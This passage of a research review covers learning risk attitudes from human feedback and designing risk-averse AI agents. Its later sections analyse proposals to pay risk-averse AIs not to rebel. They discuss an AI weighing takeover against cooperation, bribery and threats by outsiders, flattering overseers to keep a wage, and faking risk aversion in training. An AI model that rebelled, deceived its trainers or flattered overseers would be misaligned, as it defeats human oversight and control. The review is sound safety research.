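A designer can fit the rewards and the distortions separately, using different data for each. Sun, Zhan and colleagues did this in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019), using recordings of 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout. They first learned what drivers value, such as speed and smoothness, from stretches of driving that involved no decision about another car. They then kept those rewards fixed and fitted CPT to the drivers' decisions to enter the roundabout or give way.

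The estimates were 0.98 for α and 0.67 for γ, so the drivers valued outcomes almost in proportion to their reward but overweighted small probabilities. The model predicted 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 82% for a rule based on which car would arrive first. But Sun and colleagues did not test an expected-reward version of their model, so the improvement may have come from the learned rewards rather than CPT. The published formula also seems to swap the weights for the cases where the other car yields and where it refuses, and if the code did the same, the estimate of γ means little.

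The two-stage method also depends on people valuing the same things in both kinds of data. That condition seems reasonable for a driver who wants a smooth ride with or without other cars around. It is harder to meet when the most important outcome, such as a crash, matters only in risky decisions.

In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) fitted rewards and probability weighting together. Two simulated people had to leave a room by different doors without colliding. Each was uncertain what the other would do, overweighted unlikely moves and reasoned only one or two steps ahead about the other's plans. From 100 recorded games, the learner estimated 25 reward values for each person and the probability-weighting parameter γ. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard risk-neutral method.

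Joint fitting is therefore possible in principle, but the comparison overstates what CPT contributed. The standard method also ignored the limits on the players' reasoning, so part of its error was unrelated to risk. All rewards were positive, so the learner never had to distinguish a large loss from strong loss aversion.

Tung and colleagues isolated the effect of CPT more cleanly in July 2026. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. In each scene the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times and treated its results as a lottery. They described each result by five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and number of collisions.

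Three simulated users compared pairs of actions. One maximised expected reward, with some noise. The other two followed CPT, one with the 1992 parameters and one with stronger distortions, including a loss aversion of 3. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each user's answers to infer how much each feature mattered. One learner assumed the user maximised expected reward, while the other fitted the reward and the CPT parameters together.

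They measured regret in new scenes as the gap in value between the action the user would have chosen and the one the learned model chose. For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. For the user who maximised expected reward, the simpler learner did better, because the CPT learner used data to estimate parameters it did not need. A designer who expects only mild distortions and has few comparisons could therefore reasonably choose the simpler model.

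No human subjects took part, and the CPT learner had the advantage of assuming the same formulas that generated the answers. Real raters will fit the formulas less well, although Chan and colleagues found that modelling a bias roughly correctly often works better than ignoring it.

The simulation also covers rare accidents poorly. With 50 runs, any outcome that appears in a lottery has a probability of at least 2%, and an accident with a true probability of 1% would be missing from about 61% of the lotteries. The user based on the 1992 parameters is also more extreme than the original estimates imply, because Tung and colleagues used those parameters in a different weighting formula. With the parameter for losses, their formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.7%, while the 1992 formula gives it 4.0%.

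### Removing what the learner has found

Regret in that experiment depended on the simulated user's own valuation, including the distortions. The CPT learner scored well by choosing what the user would have chosen. An agent that took the method's last step and planned with the reward alone would have scored worse whenever the distortions changed the user's choice.

In the crash example, at a crash risk of 5%, an agent that has learned the true loss of 50 takes the fast route, which has an average reward of 7.0, compared with 5 for the slow route. The judge values the fast route at −1.8 and the slow one at 4.1. Tung and colleagues measure regret by the judge's values, which gives the agent's choice a regret of 5.9. If we use average reward instead, the agent's choice has no regret and the judge's has a regret of 2. The experiment is therefore evidence for modelling the distortion, but it cannot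 show that an agent should remove it.

A designer could also model the distortions without removing them. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the agent maximises CPT value itself, so that its results match people's preferences, including the distortions.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) tested removing the distortions. A simulated person repeatedly chose between two options with unknown odds, learning from the results but judging them through strong CPT distortions. A robot observed which option the person wanted and which type of result followed, but not how much each type was worth. It was given the person's exact CPT parameters and used them to work out what the results were worth to the person. It then undid the distortion and chose an option itself.

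Koller and colleagues ran 300 trials of 300 rounds in each of two settings:

| Setting | Person alone | Person with robot | Undistorted learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option better | 82.0 | 84.1 | 100.4 |
| Safe option better | 161.4 | 159.2 | 155.9 |

When the risky option had the higher average, the robot closed only 12% of the gap between the person and an undistorted learner, and the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, the robot made the result slightly worse. If the person and the robot had both known the odds, removing a distortion could not have lowered the average reward. But both were still learning, and a cautious person settled sooner on the safe option, which was the better one. The person's early experiments may also have misled the robot, a source of error that Koller and colleagues identify as a problem for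 future work.

This test was favourable in one respect, because the robot had the exact parameters. With the wrong parameters, removing distortions can do more harm than leaving them in. Suppose a judge has no distortions and loses 490 in a crash. This judge also splits evenly between the two routes at a 1% crash risk. A learner that applies the 1992 correction infers a loss of 50, and its agent drives fast at any risk up to 8.3%, although it should do so only up to 1.0%. At a risk of 5%, the fast route averages −15.

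Smaller mistakes matter too. If the rater's loss aversion is 1.3 and the learner assumes 2.25, it infers a loss of 50 when the true loss is 93. The agent is then too bold, accepting a crash risk of up to 8.3% instead of 4.9%. Both values of loss aversion come from published research, so a designer who uses a standard figure instead of measuring the rater's loss aversion could easily make this mistake. Without any correction, the learner would have inferred a loss of 490 and the agent would have been far too cautious. Where accidents are costly, a designer should therefore correct for less than the full estimated distortion unless the rater's own choices support the full correction.

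## The case for learning a person's risk attitude and acting on it

At a crash risk of 5%, an agent that has removed the judge's distortions takes the fast route, although the judge would have refused it. This may help the judge if the refusal comes from misjudging the odds. But the judge may know the odds and still prefer a slower, safer route, in which case an agent acting for them should take the slower route.

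Such an agent still needs to separate how bad a crash is from the judge's attitude to risk, because the inflated figure of 490 would make it avoid gambles that the judge would accept. Once it does, it differs from the corrected agent only when it acts, because it keeps the judge's risk attitude and uses it to plan.

### Why caution can be rational

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible outcome. In her view, utilities and probabilities do not settle how to weigh improving the worst case against improving the best case. One person may think the best way to get what they want is to secure something moderately good, while another prefers to keep a chance of something excellent.

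Buchak treats this as a question about choosing means to an end. Easwaran (2026) explains her argument in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. According to Buchak, sensible means-ends reasoning requires that improving any possible outcome makes a gamble better, but not that the improvement counts in proportion to its probability.

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let p₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, p₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. Then

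REU = u₁ + R(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The person is sure of at least the worst outcome, so it counts in full. Each further improvement is weighted by R(p), where p is the chance of getting it and the risk function R rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, so the person is risk-avoidant. With this function, REU equals the average utility of the worse result from two independent tries at the gamble.

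Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies the formula to someone choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The chance of getting at least 4 is therefore 80%, and the chance of getting at least 6 is 30%:

Expected utility = 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

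REU with R(p) = p² = 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

Someone who maximises expected utility narrowly prefers the start-up, while the risk-avoidant person takes the stable job. With R(p) = √p, which gives more weight to the better outcomes, the start-up would be worth 4.88.

The theory can also describe the coffee drinker who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. If each cup has utility 1 and R(p) = p², a coin flip between no cups and two has an REU of 0.5, while a single cup for certain has an REU of 1. A learner using this model could recognise the drinker's caution without undervaluing the second cup. The same risk function permits both choices in the Allais paradox, as long as $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

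CPT and Buchak's theory both weight outcomes by their rank, but Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak intends hers as an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. Her theory has no reference point, so it does not permit treating the same final result differently because someone described it as a loss. An agent could therefore respect a person's concern about bad outcomes without copying every feature of their choices. If a passenger in the crash example has R(p) = p² and no other departure from expected reward, an agent acting on this attitude would take the fast route at crash risks up to 4.3%, compared with 8.3% for an agent that maximises expected reward.

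### The defence of expected utility

Defenders of expected utility reply that this kind of caution is inconsistent. They appeal to the independence axiom, the principle that if two options share the same chance of the same result, that shared part should not affect which option is better. Allais's choices violate this axiom, and so does REU whenever R is not a straight line.

The violation can cost money. Suppose someone has R(p) = p² and values each dollar equally. They hold a ticket that pays $100 with probability 90% and otherwise gives them a gamble with an 80% chance of $200. The ticket's REU is $96.68. A dealer offers to replace the gamble with a sure $100 for a fee of $3. They accept because this guarantees them $97.

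Now suppose the 10% event happens. Taken alone, the gamble has an REU of 0.8² × $200 = $128, so the person prefers it to the sure $100. The dealer sells it back for $1. The person now holds what the original ticket would have given them, minus $4. If the 10% event does not happen, they are still $3 worse off than if they had refused to trade.

A person who maximises expected utility would never pay both fees, however risk-averse. Both versions of the ticket pay $100 in the same 90% of cases, so this person would compare only the gamble and the sure $100, and prefer the same one before and after the draw.

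Someone who foresees their own change of mind can refuse the first trade, but foresight does not always help. If the ticket let them choose between the gamble and the sure $100 after the draw, they would know in advance that they would gamble. So they would pay $3 to have the gamble removed and end up with $97, when they could have had $100 by declining the gamble.

Buchak considers the charge that people with such preferences accept sure losses or give up sure gains, and argues that it does not show they are irrational. One possible answer is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. That is hard for people, but an engineer could build an agent that does it. The agent would collect the $100 without paying a fee. But it would refuse the gamble after the draw, even though its user, if asked then, would tell it to accept. The designer would have to decide whether to follow the user's attitude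 before the draw or after it.

Expected utility also has difficulty with cautious people. It represents caution as a curve in the utility function, and Lazzati and Metelli's method learns this curve. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, at any level of wealth. If their utility function is exponential, a common choice in engineering, they must also refuse any coin flip that could lose them $800, no matter how large the prize. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result in 2000. Someone with R(p) = p² and a straight-line utility would also refuse the small bet, but would accept a coin flip that risked $800 for a prize above $2,400.

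In a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma pointed out that a designer who insists on expected utility must still decide how cautious the agent should be. People's attitudes to small and large stakes tend to be inconsistent by the standard of expected utility, and the theory does not identify which attitude they should change.

### Measuring the bad tail

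Engineers often describe caution with a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The plain average is one example. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one option never costs more than another, it does not count as riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the number by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every possible cost doubles the number.
- Combining two risks never gives a higher number than adding up their separate numbers.

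The last condition means that spreading risks around cannot make things look worse.

The best-known coherent measure after the average is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the results over the worst given share of cases. In the earlier example, agent A always saves one hour, while agent B usually saves three but destroys 197 hours of work on 1% of runs. Measured in hours saved, their scores are:

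| Share of runs counted | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1 | −197 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | −37 |
| Worst 50% | 1 | −1 |
| All runs | 1 | 1 |

The worst 5% of B's runs consist of the 1% that destroy work and another 4% that save three hours, so their average is (−197 + 4 × 3) / 5 = −37 hours. A designer can choose any attitude between indifference to spread and concern only for the worst case by changing the share of runs included in the average.

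If the score covers only a narrow share of the worst runs, it leaves out improvements to the others. The score for the worst 1% of runs would be −197 even if B saved 300 hours on every successful run. This conflicts with Buchak's requirement that every possible improvement should count for something. A weighted average of CVaR and the ordinary mean would meet this requirement and still be coherent.

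Every coherent measure can also be described as a pessimistic average. The person considers a set of possible odds, called the risk envelope, and values each option at its lowest average under any of those odds. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the envelope allows any outcome's probability to be up to 20 times its true value. B's 1% chance of disaster becomes 20%, so its value is again 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 197 = −37.

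The envelope can also represent doubt about the odds. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns in 1961, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to bet on the known urn whether red or black wins the $10 prize. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both preferences, but an envelope from 30% to 70% does. With that envelope, either bet on the unknown urn is worth $3, compared with $5 for the known one. This is useful for AI agents because users rarely know an agent's true failure rate.

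### Inferring the envelope from behaviour

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, by Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar and Pavone, shows how a learner can infer someone's risk envelope. In the two-route example, suppose the learner knows that a crash is worth −50 and sees a driver take the fast route. The fast route's average must then be at least 5 under every set of odds in the driver's envelope, so the envelope contains no crash probability above 8.3%.

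The learner starts with every possible set of odds and, after each observed decision, removes those inconsistent with it. The remaining set always contains the true envelope, as long as the person makes no mistakes. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 decisions were enough for a close match. If the costs are also unknown, the method first estimates the products of costs and probabilities, then approximately separates the costs from the probabilities.

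This exact method becomes unmanageable when people make a series of decisions and plan for what might happen next. For their driving study, Singh and colleagues therefore used a simpler envelope, with upper and lower limits on the probability of each event. They fitted these limits and the person's cost function together. To allow for the person's mistakes, they kept the Boltzmann formula but applied it to the pessimistic average instead of the ordinary one.

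#### The driving game

Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow another car in a simulator. They were told to stay as close behind it as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on, sped up or braked (30% probability each) or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

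The comparison model used the same kinds of cost, the same planning horizon and the Boltzmann formula, but it assumed that drivers minimised their average cost under the true odds. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car more accurately for all ten people. Its error was 2.6% to 22.0% lower, and about 11% lower on average.

The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral model for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. The fitted envelope gave braking a probability between roughly 50% and 85%. When the cars came unusually close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that this driver would brake, with a probability of 89%, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further. The risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. For another driver, who followed at about three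 car lengths, the fitted envelope was close to the true odds and the two models performed about equally well.

Singh and colleagues argue that changing the costs alone could not have produced these gains. For the most cautious driver, the two models inferred similar costs, except that the penalty for getting too close was about twice as large in the risk-sensitive model. The test used driving that was not in the training data, so the gains reflect more than a closer fit to that data. But testing ten people for one minute each is not enough to show how often the method would help, and the risk-sensitive model had more parameters to adjust.

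The study is weaker evidence that the model found people's attitudes to risk. A cautious driver who knew the odds would have an envelope that included the true 30% chance of braking. The cautious participant's envelope started at about 50%, so this person may have believed that the leading car braked more often than it did. Another participant's envelope gave braking a very low probability, which is hard to explain as caution. An agent that copied either envelope could act on a false belief that its user would want corrected. Telling participants the odds, or asking what they believed, would have helped to distinguish attitudes to risk from mistaken beliefs.

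### Matching an agent to its user

In its 2024 report on risk alignment, which OpenAI funded, Rethink Priorities compares two ways of designing an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their risk attitude, much as a personal assistant tries to act as the client would. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets its risk attitude, and the user picks from a menu of such tools, as people do with retirement funds.

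Whether an agent should act on a person's risk attitude depends partly on why that attitude matters to the person. A financial adviser might secretly gamble a cautious client's savings and win. If the client's caution is only a strategy for having enough money, the client has lost nothing, and an agent may use a different strategy if it works better. If the client also cares about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has wronged them even though the bet paid off. Buchak defends caution as a strategy. Her defence can show that a cautious user is rational, but not, without further argument, that an agent must copy the user's caution.

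Buchak proposes a principle for making decisions on behalf of others. If we know a person's risk attitude, we should use it, and if we don't, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Her example is a carpool driver who finds the rear seat belts broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without working belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Rethink Priorities objects that excessive caution also does harm, because it deprives people of chances they would have wanted. Giving losses priority over missed gains already assumes a good deal of risk aversion.

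#### When copying goes wrong

Copying a user's risk attitudes can fail even if the agent has measured them correctly, because the attitudes may conflict with each other. Rethink Priorities cites figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to about $390,000 and never lost more than 14%, while an aggressive one grew to about $892,000 but at one point lost 44%. If a client hates losses along the way and also fears a poor retirement, those attitudes favor different portfolios, and the agent cannot fully act on both.

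Caution about one outcome can also produce recklessness about another. A self-driving car that learns only that its passenger hates being late might speed. Some risk attitudes are unacceptable no matter who holds them, so the report favours limits on what users can choose. A developer could still let the agent adapt to its user within those limits.

#### Measuring the attitude

The greater obstacle may be finding out what a user's attitude is. An agent that books flights could offer a choice between two itineraries. The first has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, while the second has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so the user's choice suggests their attitude to uncertain travel times.

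Answers to hypothetical questions about risk are unreliable. Rethink Priorities reviews studies in which people were more cautious with real money at stake than in hypothetical choices, and more cautious still when the real stakes were larger. Even which people appear most risk-averse depends on the method used to measure risk aversion. An agent that fitted a detailed model to a few hypothetical choices could therefore end up with a model that reflects how the questions were asked more than the user's attitude to risk.

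A more direct question may work better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and their answers predicted how they chose in experiments with real payoffs. Their risk attitudes in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor explained about 60% of the variation. Attitudes still varied a lot between areas, so someone who risks missing flights may still be careful with a pension.

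The report proposes using this question to sort users into five classes, each with its own type of agent. For an international flight, the most cautious agent would get its user to the airport six hours early, the average agent three hours and the boldest agent one hour. The agent could then adjust to the user's behaviour in that area, without applying what it learned about flights to investments. After a bad result, it could tell the user how likely it had been and ask whether they still wanted the agent to take such risks. The agent would learn more from the answer than from a rating of the result, which mixes the user's attitude to risk with their luck.

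Rethink Priorities concludes that the case for off-the-shelf tools is stronger, partly because developers can test them and publish their track records. But its report does not test the five classes on users. A single score for a user's overall willingness to take risks may also be a poor guide to how an agent should treat a 1% chance of deleting their files, since Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion.

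### One agent deciding for many people

A person usually makes a risky decision once, while a developer's settings can apply to millions of decisions. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one flip but accept a hundred. A single flip gains $125 on average but loses money half the time. A hundred flips gain $12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time.

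The kind of caution Buchak describes leads to the same reversal. With R(p) = p² and each dollar worth the same, one flip has an REU of −$312.50, while a hundred flips together have an REU of about $7,600. An agent that evaluates each flip separately would refuse all hundred, although its user would want the whole series. Copying a person's risk attitude therefore requires deciding how many choices to evaluate together.

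Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose decision an artificial agent is making, which she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for the individual user, who faces one choice, or for the designer or regulator, who sets the policy for all users' choices. Risk aversion is common in individual choices and often seems reasonable, so from the user's position the agent should be risk-averse or at least have a setting for risk aversion. From the designer's position, she argues, the agent should be risk-neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly gives better results overall.

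Suppose 10,000 users each have an agent that must choose between the sure $100 and the ticket with an 80% chance of $130. If the agents all choose the sure amount, the users receive $1 million in total. If they all choose the ticket, the users receive about $1.04 million, and the chance of receiving less than $1 million is negligible. But about 2,000 users get nothing. Each of them might have preferred the $100, and the other users' extra winnings do not compensate them unless someone shares the money out.

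The argument for neutrality also depends on the agents' results being largely independent. If all 10,000 tickets depended on the same draw, there would be a 20% chance that nobody received anything, however many users there were. Copies of one AI model may share a flaw, so their failures could be correlated. A designer looking at the total would then also have a reason for caution. Some proposals for deliberately risk-averse AI address a different danger, that an agent's goals are wrong.

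Thoma gives two reasons for taking the user's position, both of which support adjustable settings. First, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that they did not control and that makes sense only as part of a larger policy. Second, when reasonable people disagree about how to trade off risks, companies and governments should perhaps let each person decide.

Letting users adjust their agents' risk settings can leave everyone worse off when the agents affect one another. If every car owner chooses a setting that favours their own car, all of them may be less safe than under a common rule. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that a designer can look for the set of driving styles that is safest for everybody, while an individual must take the other cars' behaviour as given. Users might accept a common rule for that reason, so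 here the two positions can lead to the same design.

They still conflict in the ticket example, where no agent's choice affects another user. Thoma argues that this makes it hard to say designers and users share responsibility for what an agent does, because one of them may reject a choice that the other can justify. Respect for the user's attitude is also a weaker reason to act on it when the risk falls on someone else. A passenger may accept a higher chance of a crash to save time, but a pedestrian in the car's path has not agreed to it.

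## The case for setting an agent's risk attitude by design

A passenger and a pedestrian may want a self-driving car to take different risks, but the car can have only one attitude to risk at a time. Its developer could choose that attitude and train it in, regardless of what feedback reveals about the passenger. One reason to do so is that agents matched to reckless users could pose serious threats to others, as Rethink Priorities warns. Another is that training may leave an agent misaligned, pursuing goals its developers never intended, and a cautious misaligned agent may do less damage than a bold one.

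Some methods apply the chosen attitude to the reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR to make a language model avoid low-scoring results, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) lets the developer set the level of caution when the model runs. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill instead propose making AI systems risk-averse about their own resources.

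### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips. It believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it all the universe's resources and will otherwise leave it with nothing. Developers could pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money on paperclips, subject to some vetting. But if it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will refuse any payment worth less than half the universe's resources.

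A much smaller payment would be enough if each extra dollar mattered less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a particular form of this attitude, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

u(x) = 1 − exp(−ρx)

Here x is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and ρ sets how risk-averse it is. With ρ = 0.01, the main example, $40 has a utility of 0.330 and $100 has a utility of 0.632. An even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316, slightly less than that of a sure $40. The AI would still take the gamble over any sure amount below about $38.

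Utility can never exceed 1 under this formula, so a 50% chance of the whole universe is worth only 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that its developers will pay as promised. Cooperation is then worth 0.51 × u(x), and a payment of $394 raises this above 0.5. A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts would want 98% of the universe to cooperate. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying far more, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AIs may matter morally.

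"Constant" means that the AI's caution does not depend on its wealth. Adding y dollars to every outcome multiplies each exponential term by exp(−ρy), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The AI makes the same choices with $1 in the bank as with $1 million, so getting richer would not make it more inclined to rebel. Trainers can also work out which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns.

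This is the exponential utility mentioned earlier, which can make a person refuse enormous prizes. That is a flaw in a model of people, but a safeguard against rebellion is meant to make an agent refuse such prizes.

CARA stays within expected utility theory because all the caution comes from the curve of u, and probabilities keep their ordinary weight. The dealer who collected two fees from the person with R(p) = p² could not do the same to a CARA agent. Repeating a gamble doesn't change the agent's choice either. It refuses a gamble when the average of exp(−ρ × gain) is above 1. These averages multiply for independent gambles, so if the average for one coin flip is above 1, the average for a hundred flips is too. An agent that refuses one flip therefore refuses the whole series, unlike someone with Buchak's kind of caution.

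Developers would not have to set ρ precisely. If ρ were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the payment needed to prevent rebellion would be about $3.94 million. That is roughly $1,000 a day, less than the work of a very capable system might be worth. But an AI that is too risk-averse could prefer stealing a small amount to cooperating for a larger but less certain payment. For example, if it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it steals when ρ is above about 0.07.

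The safeguard works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of winning for it to work, but they hope that earlier, weaker systems would help people align that AI.

### Whether a cautious AI would be useful

The proposal covers only the AI's attitude to risks with its own resources. Much useful work involves taking risks, and developers can use the AI's pay to give it a different attitude to risks with other people's resources. Thornley and MacAskill compare this with hedge funds, whose traders are cautious with their own money but have bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's.

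The choice between a sure $100 and a ticket with an 80% chance of $130 shows how this could work. An AI with ρ = 0.01 would take the sure $100 for itself, because the $100 has a utility of 0.632 and the ticket has an expected utility of 0.582. If the money goes to a user who pays the AI a 10% commission, the AI chooses the ticket, which is worth 0.098 to it, compared with 0.095 for the sure amount. The choice changes because the utility curve is almost a straight line over such small sums.

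Making the AI cautious about its own money does not settle how it should handle risk on a user's behalf, so a developer could combine this safeguard with any of the other views about feedback. The developer could pay the AI according to how well it acts on the user's own risk attitude, or according to how well it maximises the user's average result.

Payment might also lead a misaligned AI to do better work. Suppose that solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, but a risk-averse AI with ρ = 0.01 would do it for about $2.

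CARA utility is bounded above but not below, so large losses count enormously. With ρ = 0.01, an AI would pay $540 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare might refuse a valuable instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

### From $100 to astronomical stakes

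Trainers can afford to offer an AI only small gambles, but its caution has to hold when the prize is control of the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a toy version of this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), mainly on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The prizes were at most $100 in training but far larger than the world economy in the most extreme test questions, and the stakes spanned 98 orders of magnitude.

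*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes training data whose correct answers came from the CARA formula with ρ = 0.01, so nobody had to rate answers. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 questions with worked answers. A variant called tie training replaced 300 of them with questions in which two or three options were equally good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used 600 pairs of answers, in which the better answer followed CARA and the worse one maximised expected value. Zhang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

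One medium-stakes test question gives the model a bank balance of $70,000. It can take an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and it loses the whole balance if the gamble fails. The first option is correct, even though the second has a far higher average payoff, because at these stakes an agent with ρ = 0.01 in effect compares only the chances of losing.

At astronomical stakes, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option at these rates:

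| Method | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs, although recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that the training did not significantly reduce general knowledge. The risk aversion partially carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

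Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned caution is still too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe. If failures were independent, a model that chooses safely 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten choices without rebelling. The gambles were also hypothetical. Thornley and MacAskill propose offering real ones in training, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and letting the AI spend what it wins.

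How often a trained model makes the risk-averse choice depends on the form of the question as well as the stakes. Dhoot and colleagues changed the form, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely". Two Qwen models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods then made the risk-averse choice only 46% to 57% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues reached 90% and 95% on these models with character training, which teaches a model to behave as if a written description of a risk-averse character were always in its instructions. Those figures come from the best of twelve descriptions, so they overstate how well the method typically works. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model also became too cautious about gambles that are only slightly better than the alternative under CARA.

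### Objections and replies

Payment works best when somebody can judge the work. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's proposal, Steven Byrnes imagined an AI that advises people on how to align a more powerful one. If it earns money only when they accept its plan, it does better by telling them what they want to hear. Thornley replied that the AI should get a wage even if they reject its plan, as long as it does what people ask and nobody catches it misbehaving. It would get a bonus later if the advice turned out to be good. An AI that gave honest advice would then keep its wage and have a chance of earning the bonus.

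However, the bonus would be a weak incentive. A wage worth $500 already has a utility of 0.9933, so no bonus can add more than 0.0067. If honest advice made the AI one percentage point more likely to lose its wage, perhaps because people mistook an unwelcome finding for sabotage, the AI would do better to flatter them, however large the bonus. A lower wage would leave more room for the bonus but make rebellion more attractive. Audits, or criticism from a second AI, might work better because they would put the wage at risk when the work is poor.

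Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's help. Thornley and MacAskill expect the AI to trust its developers more, since they can build up a record of paying and an outsider's message might be a test. If the AI sees a 51% chance that the developers will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that the outsider will pay, it stays loyal even if the outsider offers the universe. But if it thinks the outsider is 60% likely to pay and the developers only 51%, it prefers $190 from the outsider to any sum from the developers.

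Threats may be harder to resist than bribes, because CARA gives large losses so much weight. In the same LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked what the AI would do if a foreign adversary threatened to destroy its data centres unless it secretly helped the adversary. Thornley thought refusing would probably still be the safer choice, but said the question needs more analysis.

An AI with ambitious goals might fake risk aversion in training and rebel when it had a real chance. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this would defeat the safeguard. They think such faking is less likely than with other training targets, because risk aversion is simple enough to instil before an AI can plan the deception. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned from 32 examples to make risk-averse choices and to describe itself as risk-averse. Alex Mallen, who commented on an earlier draft, thinks the danger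 is about as great as with other targets. Testing an AI on hypothetical gambles can't resolve this disagreement, because an AI that was faking could give the same answers as one that was not.

Even a genuinely risk-averse AI might abandon its risk aversion on reflection. It might decide, for example, that it makes no sense to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this preference looks unwise, but they see no obvious reason for the AI to give it up, because the usual arguments against risk aversion, such as the dealer's trades and the repeated coin flips, don't apply to CARA. That defence applies to an agent that follows the CARA formula. A model that makes the safe choice 70% of the time is already inconsistent, and further reasoning could make it more or less risk-averse.

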